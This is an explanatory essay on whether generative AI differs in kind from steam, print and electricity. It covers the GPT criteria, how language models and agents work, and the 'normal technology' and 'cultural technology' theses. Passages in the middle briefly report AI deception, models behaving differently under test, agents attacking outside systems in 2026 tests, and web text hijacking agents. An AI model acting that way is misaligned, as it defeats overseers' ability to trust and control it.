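# Does AI differ in kind from earlier general-purpose technologies? The dispute over the printing press and steam engine comparisons

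## What a general-purpose technology is, and what it would mean to differ in kind

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or code, whereas most earlier AI only sorted or scored what people gave it. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, historians and engineers have compared generative AI with the printing press, the steam engine and electricity. They have used the comparison to forecast how fast AI will spread, what will happen to jobs and whether fears about it will pass. Some hold that generative AI is another tool of this kind and that history is a good guide to it. Others hold that history is misleading here because, in their view, AI is the first technology whose makers can neither foresee its outputs nor follow how it works, and the first that makes its own decisions.

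Economists call steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies. The dispute is partly about whether AI is one too, but more about what would follow if it were.

### The three criteria

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the usual criteria in 1995. As *The AI boom*, a February 2023 column in The Economist, summarizes them, a general-purpose technology is used in many industries, has an inherent potential for continued improvement, and leads to further inventions in the industries that use it. The third criterion matters most for growth. An ordinary invention raises productivity while firms adopt it, and the effect fades once everyone has it. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) explains that a general-purpose technology keeps restarting this cycle, because improvements in the core technology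 keep making new products and new ways of working worthwhile.

The steam engine is the standard example. It began as a pump for flooded mines and went on to drive cotton mills, ironworks, locomotives and ships. It also improved. By one estimate, the annual cost of a horsepower of steam in a Lancashire textile mill fell from about £20 in 1800 to £4 in 1910. And it prompted other inventions, above all the railway. Yet someone applying the criteria in 1800 would have had good reason to reject it. Steam then supplied about a fifth of the power in British mining and manufacturing, its cost stayed flat for the next thirty years, and historians find little sign that it prompted new textile machinery before the 1840s. Even in 1870, when steam supplied about nine-tenths of that power, mining, textiles and metalworking used almost nine-tenths of the steam.

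### How a language model works, and what turns it into an agent

The dispute centres on large language models, a kind of generative AI. A large language model is a neural network, which is a very long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a short phrase. They then train it further to follow instructions.

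During training, the developers' software gives the model the beginning of a passage, and the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the passage, so a probability of 0.2 produces a penalty of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.5 produces one of about 0.7. The software then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and moves on to more text. Developers choose the text, the design of the network and the penalty, but they do not write the parameters, which numbered 117 million in OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018 and 175 billion in its third two years later.

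Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design from 2017. According to Baily and colleagues, it first turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention scores how relevant every other token in the text is to a given one and mixes in information from those with high scores. A small neural network in the layer then reworks the result. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 such layers.

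Training a model to predict the next token can also teach it to do other useful tasks. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) gives the example of the text "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:". A correct Italian sentence usually follows such words, so a model that predicts well will give one a high probability, and a good enough predictor can therefore translate. The same holds for summaries, computer programs and answers to examination questions. The paper adds that a model may predict text well overall and still do a particular task badly.

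A model writes an answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds. After the first stage of training, a model will continue any text in any style, so developers train it further on examples of instructions with suitable replies, and on people's judgements about which of several replies is better. Since late 2024 they have also built models that write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, this has brought substantial gains on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

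An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so that it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a set task, whereas a chatbot returns its text and stops. The program around the model describes the task and lists the tools, such as commands for opening a file or searching the web. The model writes a request for one of them, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or someone stops it. Baily and colleagues mention Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic. While earlier assistants suggested single lines of code for a programmer to accept, Claude Code reads and changes the files itself, runs the tests and corrects what fails. The model is still predicting tokens, but some of those tokens now make other software run, and people disagree about whether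 that is enough to make it more than a tool.

### Whether language models qualify

Continued improvement is the least disputed of the three criteria. Baily and colleagues report that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. The price of a unit of computation also fell nearly sixtyfold in 17 years. A $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, while a $299 chip performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. Baily and colleagues also see diminishing returns, especially from more text, because developers have already used the richest sources and what remains is noisier.

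Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), using a US Census Bureau survey, puts the share of American firms that used AI in some business function around the end of 2025 at 18 per cent, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70 per cent of firms used AI. The consultancy McKinsey put the figure at 88 per cent. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the Census Bureau and McKinsey figures to coverage, because small firms make up nearly all of the Census Bureau's sample and large corporations weigh heavily in McKinsey's.

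AI use is light as well as uneven. In a Gallup poll, half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged an hour and a half a week. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which covers the firms of 734 executives, describes adoption as "widespread but shallow at most firms". Most of these surveys count older kinds of AI as well as generative AI. But steam was also a general-purpose technology that was strong in a few industries and weak in the rest, and software firms are to language models roughly what mines and mills were to steam.

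Complementary inventions are the hardest to measure. WIPO counts more than 56,000 new families of patents on generative AI in 2024 and 2025, more than in the ten years before, from applicants in diverse industries. But a patent on generative AI may be an improvement to the core technology, which counts toward a different criterion. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It found that programmers who use generative AI try more new combinations of libraries, the packages of ready-made code from which people build software. That is invention in a field that uses the technology, though programming is the field where use is heaviest. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), a study of 12.8 million new Chinese firms, found that more firms appeared after ChatGPT's release in places with stronger AI skills. Small and first-time founders accounted for all of the increase, but the gain came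 from easier entry and owed little to inventions at the frontier.

Economists who have checked AI against the criteria mostly conclude, with reservations, that it is a general-purpose technology. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), whose title uses the abbreviation for both OpenAI's models and general-purpose technologies, made the case early. It could show that the technology was improving, but its only evidence on adoption came from commercial surveys. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, concludes that generative AI "appears to exhibit" all three characteristics. Baily and colleagues report "suggestive evidence" but leave open whether firms will reorganise themselves around the technology, as every earlier general-purpose technology required.

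Those who doubt that AI is a general-purpose technology give different reasons. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argued before ChatGPT that economists had applied the label too quickly, and proposed treating AI as a large technical system instead. *Position* (2023) objected that language models are not a single recognisable technology and that most of the economy did not use them, though the second point is much weaker now. Bresnahan's own doubts, in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), are harder to dismiss. He observed that the early commercial uses of AI were very profitable but narrow, and that AI would need further innovations before it could serve many sectors.

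Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, went further in a newsletter essay from about June 2024. He points out that broadband made possible things that dial-up could not do, such as streaming films, yet nobody calls it a general-purpose technology of its own. It counts as a stage in the development of the internet. Language models look to him like the same sort of step within machine learning, and their uses look like better versions of existing products, such as Apple's voice assistant Siri. He suspects that calling language models a general-purpose technology of their own serves to shield them from the record of earlier machine learning products, which failed for a decade to deliver what was promised in medicine and education.

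Some of Karpf's argument rests on what AI products could do in 2024, before agents that work through a programming task by themselves were common, but his point about broadband does not. Where one technology stops and the next begins is partly a matter of convention. Baily and colleagues make a related point when they concede that generative AI may be only the latest form of a digital revolution whose effects are already in the productivity trend. Karpf gives no reason to stop consulting history. If he is right, though, the term "general-purpose technology" belongs to machine learning or to computing as a whole rather than to language models, and the history of the computer is a better guide than the history of steam.

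Language models clearly keep improving, have spread widely but not deeply, and show early signs of prompting inventions elsewhere. This would be enough to call them an emerging general-purpose technology, but it would not settle the dispute, because the criteria concern how a technology spreads and what inventions it prompts, not whether anyone can foresee or understand what it does. In *AI and the Economy*, for example, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) classes AI with steam and electricity as a general-purpose technology but also sets it apart from them, arguing that earlier machines replaced physical effort while AI increasingly replaces cognitive work.

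### What "differs in kind" can mean

People who say that AI differs in kind may mean that it has a property no earlier general-purpose technology had. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) make such a claim in *The Agentic Economy*, writing that "the bearer of economic action is changing". They argue that in an industrial economy a person inside a firm used machines to act, whereas now software agents, robots and automatic protocols prepare and carry out part of the action. They note that they measured the conditions for such an economy (investment, adoption, robots, electricity), not how much people delegate to agents.

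A claim that a technology is new in kind fails if an earlier technology had the same property, so the property has to be worded carefully. "Acts by itself" is too broad because it also describes a thermostat, and "helps with invention" is too broad because it also describes the microscope and the printing press. Baily and colleagues put generative AI in the same category as those two, as an "invention in the method of invention".

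Others accept that AI shares its properties with earlier machines but argue that one of those properties has passed the point where history is a reliable guide. Every labour-saving machine so far has taken over some human tasks, and people have moved to the tasks that remained. The Economist's column acknowledges that a technology able to do almost anything a typical person can do would take humanity into "uncharted economic territory". Such a machine would differ from earlier ones only in how many human tasks it could do, but people's move to other work depended on some tasks being left for them.

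The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* reports a similar argument, that AI is generally capable while earlier technologies were narrow. It replies that no past technology has pushed growth beyond three per cent a year, and that we should expect something hugely different only if the evidence is strong. This is a sensible burden of proof, but it cannot refute the argument. If general capability is a threshold that no earlier technology reached, their growth record can't show what happens above it.

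Others hold that AI differs from earlier technologies only in degree. It may be faster, cheaper or broader, but the lessons of those technologies still apply, with different numbers. Karpf holds this view, and *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) comes close to it, treating language models as cultural technologies that, like print, store and pass on what other people know. A difference of degree can still be large. The same paper suggests that language models may change this century as much as printing changed earlier ones.

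Forecasters need to know whether a difference between AI and an earlier technology invalidates the inference from the past or only changes the size or speed of the expected effect. They can test this on a given question by checking whether AI has the feature that produced the historical outcome. If AI lacks that feature, the comparison misleads on that question.

People who expect AI to leave employment intact often cite the cash machine. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* recalls that cash machines were supposed to end the job of the bank teller, but the number of tellers rose for decades because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. Each branch still needed people for the work that the machine could not do. The comparison holds for translators, for example, if cheaper translation brings a large rise in demand and some of the work remains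 with people. It fails if the model comes to do the whole job. Neither result depends on how predictable or well understood the model is. There is also a precedent for workers losing out. The Economist's column notes that mechanisation in the early Industrial Revolution sharply reduced the earnings of craftsmen while it raised the demand for unskilled workers.

So AI may resemble the steam engine in ways that matter for one question but not for another, and a property can be quite new without affecting a particular forecast.

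### Arguments by analogy

The comparisons with print and steam are arguments by analogy, and it helps to lay such an argument out in full:

1. The source, for example the printing press, has a certain property.
2. The target, AI, has the same property.
3. The source also had a further property, or led to a certain outcome.
4. So the target will probably have that further property, or lead to that outcome.

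The argument lacks a link between the shared property and the inferred one. Two cars with the same engine will probably burn similar amounts of fuel, but two red cars may not, because colour doesn't affect fuel use.

People often argue that AI will prove beneficial despite people's fears because the printing press was also feared and proved beneficial. The shared property is that people feared the technology, and the inferred property is that it does good. Dossier's essay extends the argument to nine cases from Techlashed, a timeline of technology panics by Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University. The cases are writing (which Socrates worried would weaken memory), the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet with social media. According to Dossier, critics predicted ruin in each case and people adapted.

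Whatever good the printing press did came from cheap copies, which put books in front of many more readers. The copies would have been just as cheap if no scholar had worried about them, so fear did not make the press beneficial. A defender might answer that fear does contribute, since worried people take precautions. The Economist's column says something like this about steam and electricity, whose rapid growth made people scramble for new ideas and institutions so that the change would end in broad prosperity. But on that account, the good outcome depended on people acting on their worries, so the argument does not support simply waiting for the worries to pass.

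Dossier's list is more fairly read as a track record than as an analogy. On this reading, the argument is that critics of new technology have been wrong nine times out of nine, so we should bet against them. The essay admits that AI could be the exception but relies on the record being so lopsided. The problem is how the cases were selected. People call a fear a "moral panic" once they have decided that it was groundless, or at least exaggerated. When the critics turn out to be right, historians record the episode as a public health disaster, and it never appears on a timeline of panics.

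Leaded petrol is such an episode. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Three years later five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died of poisoning from it. In May 1925, at a conference called by the US Surgeon General, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes would spread the lead among the public. Sales continued, and the fumes harmed people's health, especially children's. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. Asbestos has a similar history. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harm from its dust in 1898.

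Such omissions can hide how often critics were right. Suppose people had feared twenty technologies and been right about eight. A list of the other twelve would show the critics wrong every time, even though 40 per cent of the fears were justified. Leaded petrol could be excluded because it was a fuel additive rather than a general-purpose technology, but the same rule would exclude the Kodak camera and most of the other entries, leaving two or three, too few for a track record. It is also not obvious that all nine entries were successes. For the internet and social media, the essay's evidence is "and yet here we all are", which shows that people survived these technologies but not that they benefited from them.

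None of this supports the critics of AI. The argument "People feared leaded petrol and were right, people fear AI, so they are right again" has the same fault. A better argument from the printing press would start from something the press did. It made copies of texts cheap, which let more readers compare what they read and find errors. Language models also make text cheap, so they might have a similar effect. This could easily be wrong, for instance if readers cannot trace a language model's statements to anything they could compare them with, but evidence about the press and language models can count for or against it.

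## The case that AI is a tool like earlier technologies

Two groups of researchers have based their case for continuity on what technologies do rather than on how people once felt about them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change society slowly and under human control, as electricity did. Political scientist Henry Farrell, psychologist Alison Gopnik, statistician Cosma Shalizi and sociologist James Evans compare language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and think steam and electricity are the wrong comparison. A reader can accept either group's argument without accepting the other's.

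### What "normal technology" means

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe today's AI as a tool and argue that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence does not help people understand its effects on society. They predict that this will stay true for the foreseeable future, and that the large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. They also recommend that people keep AI under their control, which they think requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their prediction depends partly on people following this recommendation, since they accept that people could choose a very different future.

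Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything and acts on its own goals. The best-known recent statement of that view is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI systems speed up AI research until, within a few years, people can barely control them. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they are not playing AI down by calling it normal.

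Narayanan and Kapoor made further concessions in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Few observers foresaw how many people would use chatbots as companions, or that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions. Many predicted that AI would be used to manipulate elections, but this did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can predict AI's social effects three to five years from now, even if the technology stops improving. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but included "normal" to mark their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception.

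Critics have attacked the word anyway. *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Farrell, 2025) quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who worries that it implies AI behaves in understandable ways, like technologies people already know. The concession about unpredictability doesn't answer this worry, because it concerns how society responds to AI, while Zuckerman's worry is about how the machine itself behaves. Cars, for example, had social effects that nobody foresaw, even though engineers knew how they worked.

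Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects on political grounds. In her November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, she argues that calling AI the latest in a long line of mainstream technologies makes it sound like the next step in inevitable progress (Watters, 2026). She draws on the historian David Noble's *Forces of Production*, which argues that the engineers who automated American factories after the Second World War served the owners and government agencies that employed them, and that talk of progress shielded their choices from political scrutiny. She also finds it strange to call any aspect of AI normal after months of hacks and outages.

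Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and part of it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both "mundane" and "inevitable", and they expect AI to bring the harms that earlier technologies brought in capitalist societies, such as inequality. But her question about power is still open. Narayanan and Kapoor write that slow change gives "us" many chances to shape AI, and they define "us" as individuals, organisations, institutions and policymakers. If the companies that own the systems get most of those chances, everyone else could have little say even if change is slow.

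### From invention to diffusion

The forecast of slow change rests on a sequence of stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, that let AI do more tasks. Innovation turns these methods into products. In adoption, people learn to use the products and change their habits. Diffusion then requires organisations, laws and institutions to change as well, and many parties often have to act together. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, not when developers build it, so a sudden improvement in what models can do need not produce an equally sudden change in their effects.

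In one of their examples, OpenAI engineers work with John Deere, the farm machinery maker, and directly with farmers on personalised advice about applying pesticide. The first stage produces a model that can reason about weeds and chemicals. Someone then has to build a product around it that uses data from a particular farm. Farmers have to find out when the advice is good, and each growing season gives them only one set of results. Wider use might also require changes to insurance or spraying rules. A better model would help with the first steps, but farmers would still have to wait for crops to grow before they could judge its advice.

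Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who report rapid adoption confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can put a new feature in front of hundreds of millions of people in a day, but almost a year after OpenAI first offered models that write a chain of thought, fewer than one per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. They concede that instant deployment is new. In the 1990s computers were expensive and dial-up was slow, so people had years to get used to the internet, whereas now they must decide whether to use each AI feature as soon as they hear of it. They think this makes diffusion slightly faster and makes it feel much faster, which would be a difference of degree.

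The stages also explain why they reject technological determinism, the view that a technology's own features determine its effects on society. They cite Kokotajlo himself, who in 2021 published a forecast of the next five years of AI. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and report that he conceded he had mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it fits their view that even a good forecast of models' capabilities does little to predict how people will use them.

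*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay that oliviahelens published on Substack and then on a discussion forum, accepts much of this but denies that it shows AI to be normal. It argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". A change can take fifty years and still be unlike any before it. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from slow diffusion that AI is the same kind of thing as electricity, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they make no such inference. They claim only that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they do not sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They could therefore agree that AI's makers cannot foresee its outputs or understand how it works, and still expect hospitals and law firms to take decades to reorganise around it.

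### Limits that lie outside the machine

Many people who expect superintelligence think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this is close. Their main reply, though, is that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so improving its design can't remove them.

One such limit is the need for experience, which Narayanan discussed with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). Many failures of self-driving cars and travel-booking agents appear only on real roads and with real airlines, and people are reluctant to serve as test subjects when a mistake could lose money or kill someone. Competition is another limit. When Cotra asked about an AI that could run a successful company, Narayanan answered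 that business success requires an edge over rivals, who could use the same AI. Some outcomes also depend heavily on chance. Narayanan and Kapoor think skilled people already forecast elections about as well as the available information allows, so extra computation would add little.

Cotra challenges the limit on experience, arguing that developers might train a system on games, computer code and simulated worlds, where it can practise easily, and find that its skills carry over to real work. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his speed limit. Cotra also points out that the most cautious adopters determine when AI reaches every job, while the danger depends on the least cautious, such as criminals, who don't wait for regulators or reorganise departments before using it.

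Narayanan and Kapoor accept this last point. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption, and that their argument about misuse has always been a different one. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who discussed whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, he agrees with them about jobs and growth but not about danger. The stages therefore support a forecast about the economy, but they are little reason to worry less about hackers or makers of biological weapons.

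Comparisons with earlier technologies reveal even less about whether AI might act against its users' wishes. Here Narayanan and Kapoor rely on how organisations hand out responsibility. They argue that a system has to make less important decisions reliably long before a firm lets it make consequential ones, and that a system that misreads its instructions will fail at that earlier stage. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. In the guide they add that people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of giving a system goals that match what people want, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

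The critic replies that organisations will not wait that long. The United States military already uses AI widely, and developers who believe they are in a race have reason to tolerate errors. A trial period protects people only if a system behaves the same way in the trial as it will later, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. Of all the parts of their thesis, history gives the least support to their confidence about control, because nobody had to check whether a steam engine was behaving well only during inspections. The incidents of 2026, when AI agents attacked outside systems during tests, also bear most directly on this part.

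### Deciding, executing and delivering

Software engineering is the hardest case for a forecast of slow change, because AI has advanced furthest there and programmers have adopted it fastest. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk for the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan said that AI now writes most code but that the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before.

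Narayanan's explanation is that most cognitive work has three layers, which he calls the "decide, execute, deliver sandwich". In software, an engineer first works out what the problem is, whether it is worth solving and how to design a solution, then writes and corrects the code. Finally, someone has to check the software, fit it into the customer's systems, maintain it and answer for it if it fails. He puts each layer at roughly a third of the job and says that AI compresses the middle one.

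If execution takes a third of an engineer's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the same job takes two-thirds as long, and the engineer can do at most one and a half times as much, however fast the AI becomes. Narayanan reports that the gain is smaller in practice because the outer layers have grown to fill the time saved.

The account resembles the story of the bank teller and the cash machine. It also offers a reason why some work should remain with people. Checking code is a skill that AI may acquire, but accountability is a role that other people assign. A customer who loses money wants a person or a company to hold responsible. Mounk objected that this may describe present organisations more than future ones. Firms designed around AI from the start might let it do much of the deciding and checking, and have a human sign off at the end.

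Narayanan's earlier remarks lend this objection some support. In the conversation with Cotra, she described a world in which chief executives are in charge on paper but let AI make all the decisions because every competitor does. He replied that "we're definitely headed for that world", gradually and over decades, and that he was not sure it was a safety risk. If he is right, AI will eventually take over the first layer as well. People would still be responsible for the decisions, but it is hard to say how many jobs that would provide. The evidence so far comes mainly from one occupation over a few years. It refutes the prediction that programmers would become redundant once AI could write the code, but it cannot show how long the outer layers will last.

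### Resilience

If nobody can foresee the social effects of AI, governments cannot prepare for each one separately. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation has had some success with nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI, because the methods are widely known and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A policy that depends on a single barrier also fails badly if that barrier is breached.

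Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. After internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and repaired faults faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, programs have been better than people at finding weaknesses in software. These programs are free to download, and they have helped defenders a good deal because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences at later stages of an attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker had help from AI.

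They do not rule out restrictions, but they ask for a stronger justification the more a measure acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They also cite cases of government overreach, such as American export controls on encryption software. Courts and officials later undid those controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

The precedents have weaknesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit several. Teenagers could once bring down leading websites, and AI could again give attackers the advantage, with schools, hospitals and power grids most exposed. The American government has so far invested little in the defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They also treat a ban imposed after harm is proven as less extraordinary than a preemptive one, but leaded petrol shows how much damage can occur before such a ban. People could not adapt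 to lead in the air, so the remedy was to stop selling the fuel, which took most of a century.

Resilience also depends on the first disasters being small enough to learn from. Narayanan agreed with Cotra that he makes two assumptions, that defenders will keep up if they build their defences step by step, and that there will be clear warning if they do not. She asked what should happen if a trial found that AI could already guide secondary-school students through making smallpox. He said he could see a case for some version of a pause if the evidence was compelling and freely available models were not already as capable. The two therefore disagree more about whether there will be time to recognise an emergency than about what to do in one.

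### Is the thesis too weak to be wrong?

Another objection is that nothing could refute the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They say that many readers find their view almost tautological, and they agree that it is "a very weak claim". They say anyone who accepts that a long chain of causes separates AI's capabilities from its effects on society already holds this view. They think it is worth stating because people who expect superintelligence deny it. They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

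The critic finds the same weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have the help of AI. The claim is true by definition, the critic argues, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it. This definition can hide cases where the human no longer contributes, as in chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat any computer alone. By about 2013, according to the critic, the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this happened in chess and attribute it to the computer's speed, which they expect to matter in relatively few other tasks.

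That expectation could turn out to be wrong, and so could two predictions they derive from it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls both nearly falsified. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public, were about 20 per cent behind the best human forecasters, and would match them by mid-2027 if the trend continued. Matching them would not refute the prediction, but clearly outperforming teams of trained people would. On persuasion, its evidence includes a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, when it had information about its opponent, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. This study does not settle the matter either,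 because changing someone's opinion in a debate is easier than making them act against their interests.

The thesis therefore combines a near-truism, that AI's effects depend on how people use it, with more substantial claims that the near-truism does not support. These are that the effects will take decades, that people will not need breakthroughs to control AI, and that certain human skills are near their ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the thesis might be wrong, and they expect that it would then be wrong as a whole. They think this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement.

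### What would change Narayanan's mind

Narayanan has accepted a more definite test of the timetable. In their April 2025 conversation, Cotra asked whether he would change his view of how quickly AI will affect the real world if a fairly general personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026. It would work "out of the box", handle tasks such as emails and flight bookings, and be good enough that he would choose to use it. "That would definitely be a big shift," he replied. He recalled that when GPT-4 came out, people expected such assistants within a week because they thought only capability was lacking. They then ran into other barriers. Agents could do a task once but not dependably, text on a web page could hijack them, and they lacked knowledge of the user's situation and cost too much to run. If all these barriers fell within one or two years "even for one application", he said, it would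 significantly change his evaluation.

Cotra proposed the condition, which concerns speed, and Narayanan agreed to it. An assistant that met it would be strong evidence against a timetable of decades, but weaker evidence against the claim that many limits lie outside the machine. It would not show that AI had stopped being a tool.

The two years are almost over, and the result is unclear. In the 2026 interview, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades. The essay list on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter includes no verdict on the test, though it does include a February 2026 study of the gap between what agents can do and how reliably they do it. On the other side, *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that many people already let AI answer their emails and messages without checking, which covers part of what Cotra described. Under the terms of the question, an assistant does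 the rest well enough if Narayanan would want to use it.

Programming agents have also arguably met Narayanan's condition as he worded it, since they came to write most code within about two years. He could answer with a distinction he drew in the same conversation, between tasks where errors have minor consequences and tasks where they have serious ones. A programmer can test faulty code and discard it, whereas a flight booked for the wrong day costs money at once. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that programming, the most rapid success of AI agents so far, counts for little on his test, while a good travel assistant would count for a great deal.

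### Language models as cultural and social technologies

The second argument for continuity is that language models give people a way to use information that others have accumulated. In the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that people should think of the models this way rather than as intelligent agents. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training text, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

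This description combines two older kinds of technology. In a note on the article, Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as writing, printing and sound recording did. A social technology coordinates large numbers of people by reducing complicated facts to something simpler. The standard example is a market price, which sums up what thousands of producers and buyers know about costs and wants, so a shopper can act on it without knowing the details. Bureaucratic categories summarize populations in the same way, and election results summarize opinions. Every such summary loses information. Before 2008, for example, central banks steered by a few figures that captured little about housing, and instability built up there unnoticed.

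Farrell and colleagues compare a language model to a library, because it gives people access to what others have written, and to a market, because it reduces more material than anyone could survey to a form that people can work with. A user can, for example, have a plain argument turned into ornate prose or an ornate one made plain. The model also loses information, and it does worst on whatever was rare in its training text. They therefore ask whether models will make culture more uniform by favouring the common over the rare, and who profits when a model's owners can distribute what writers produce without paying much for it. A comparison with the steam engine would not suggest these questions. They also note that earlier technologies of this type became tolerable because people built institutions around them, such as peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance for finance.

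Narayanan and Kapoor make a claim about how societies absorb any powerful technology and apply it to all of AI, while Farrell and his co-authors focus on what one kind of AI is. They expect its effects to be "markedly different" from those of steam or electricity, but leave open whether these will be as large as the effects of print. In his newsletter, Farrell remarks that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about what the social consequences will be. In their cultural account, Farrell and his co-authors offer some, but they say less about how fast the consequences will come.

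It also changes what continuity means. An ordinary tool is something a person holds and directs, which a market is not. Farrell calls markets and bureaucracies vast, impersonal systems that can crush individuals without any intent, and he compares them to monsters from horror fiction that people have lived among for two centuries. Nobody foresaw all their effects, and nobody can follow all their workings. On this view, saying that AI is like earlier technologies means that people have already built things they could not fully predict or understand. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) readily concede that much of what happens inside a language model is obscure, and that getting one to work well resembles alchemy.

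The comparison with markets and democracies is a serious answer to the claim that AI is the first technology of its kind, because it offers a precedent for the properties that are supposed to be new. The precedent is imperfect. Markets grew out of the dealings of millions of people over centuries and had no maker who might have been expected to understand them, whereas a company builds a language model on purpose and sells it. A defender of novelty could therefore limit the claim to manufactured products. Whether markets and democracies count as technologies is partly a matter of definition, as it was with broadband, but either way, people have long depended on systems they do not understand.

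The two arguments differ most on agency. Narayanan and Kapoor treat control as something people have to maintain and might lose. Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. People and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their picture of it and form new goals, and without such minds a cultural technology would have nothing to pass on. According to the *Science* article, a model only samples from the patterns in its training material, which is why it invents facts. Readers take it for an agent because stories have always carried information through invented characters, and the article suggests that chatbots are the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. The article grants that a future system might have the capacities of an agent, and that some work in robotics aims at this, but it denies that making language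 models larger will produce such a system.

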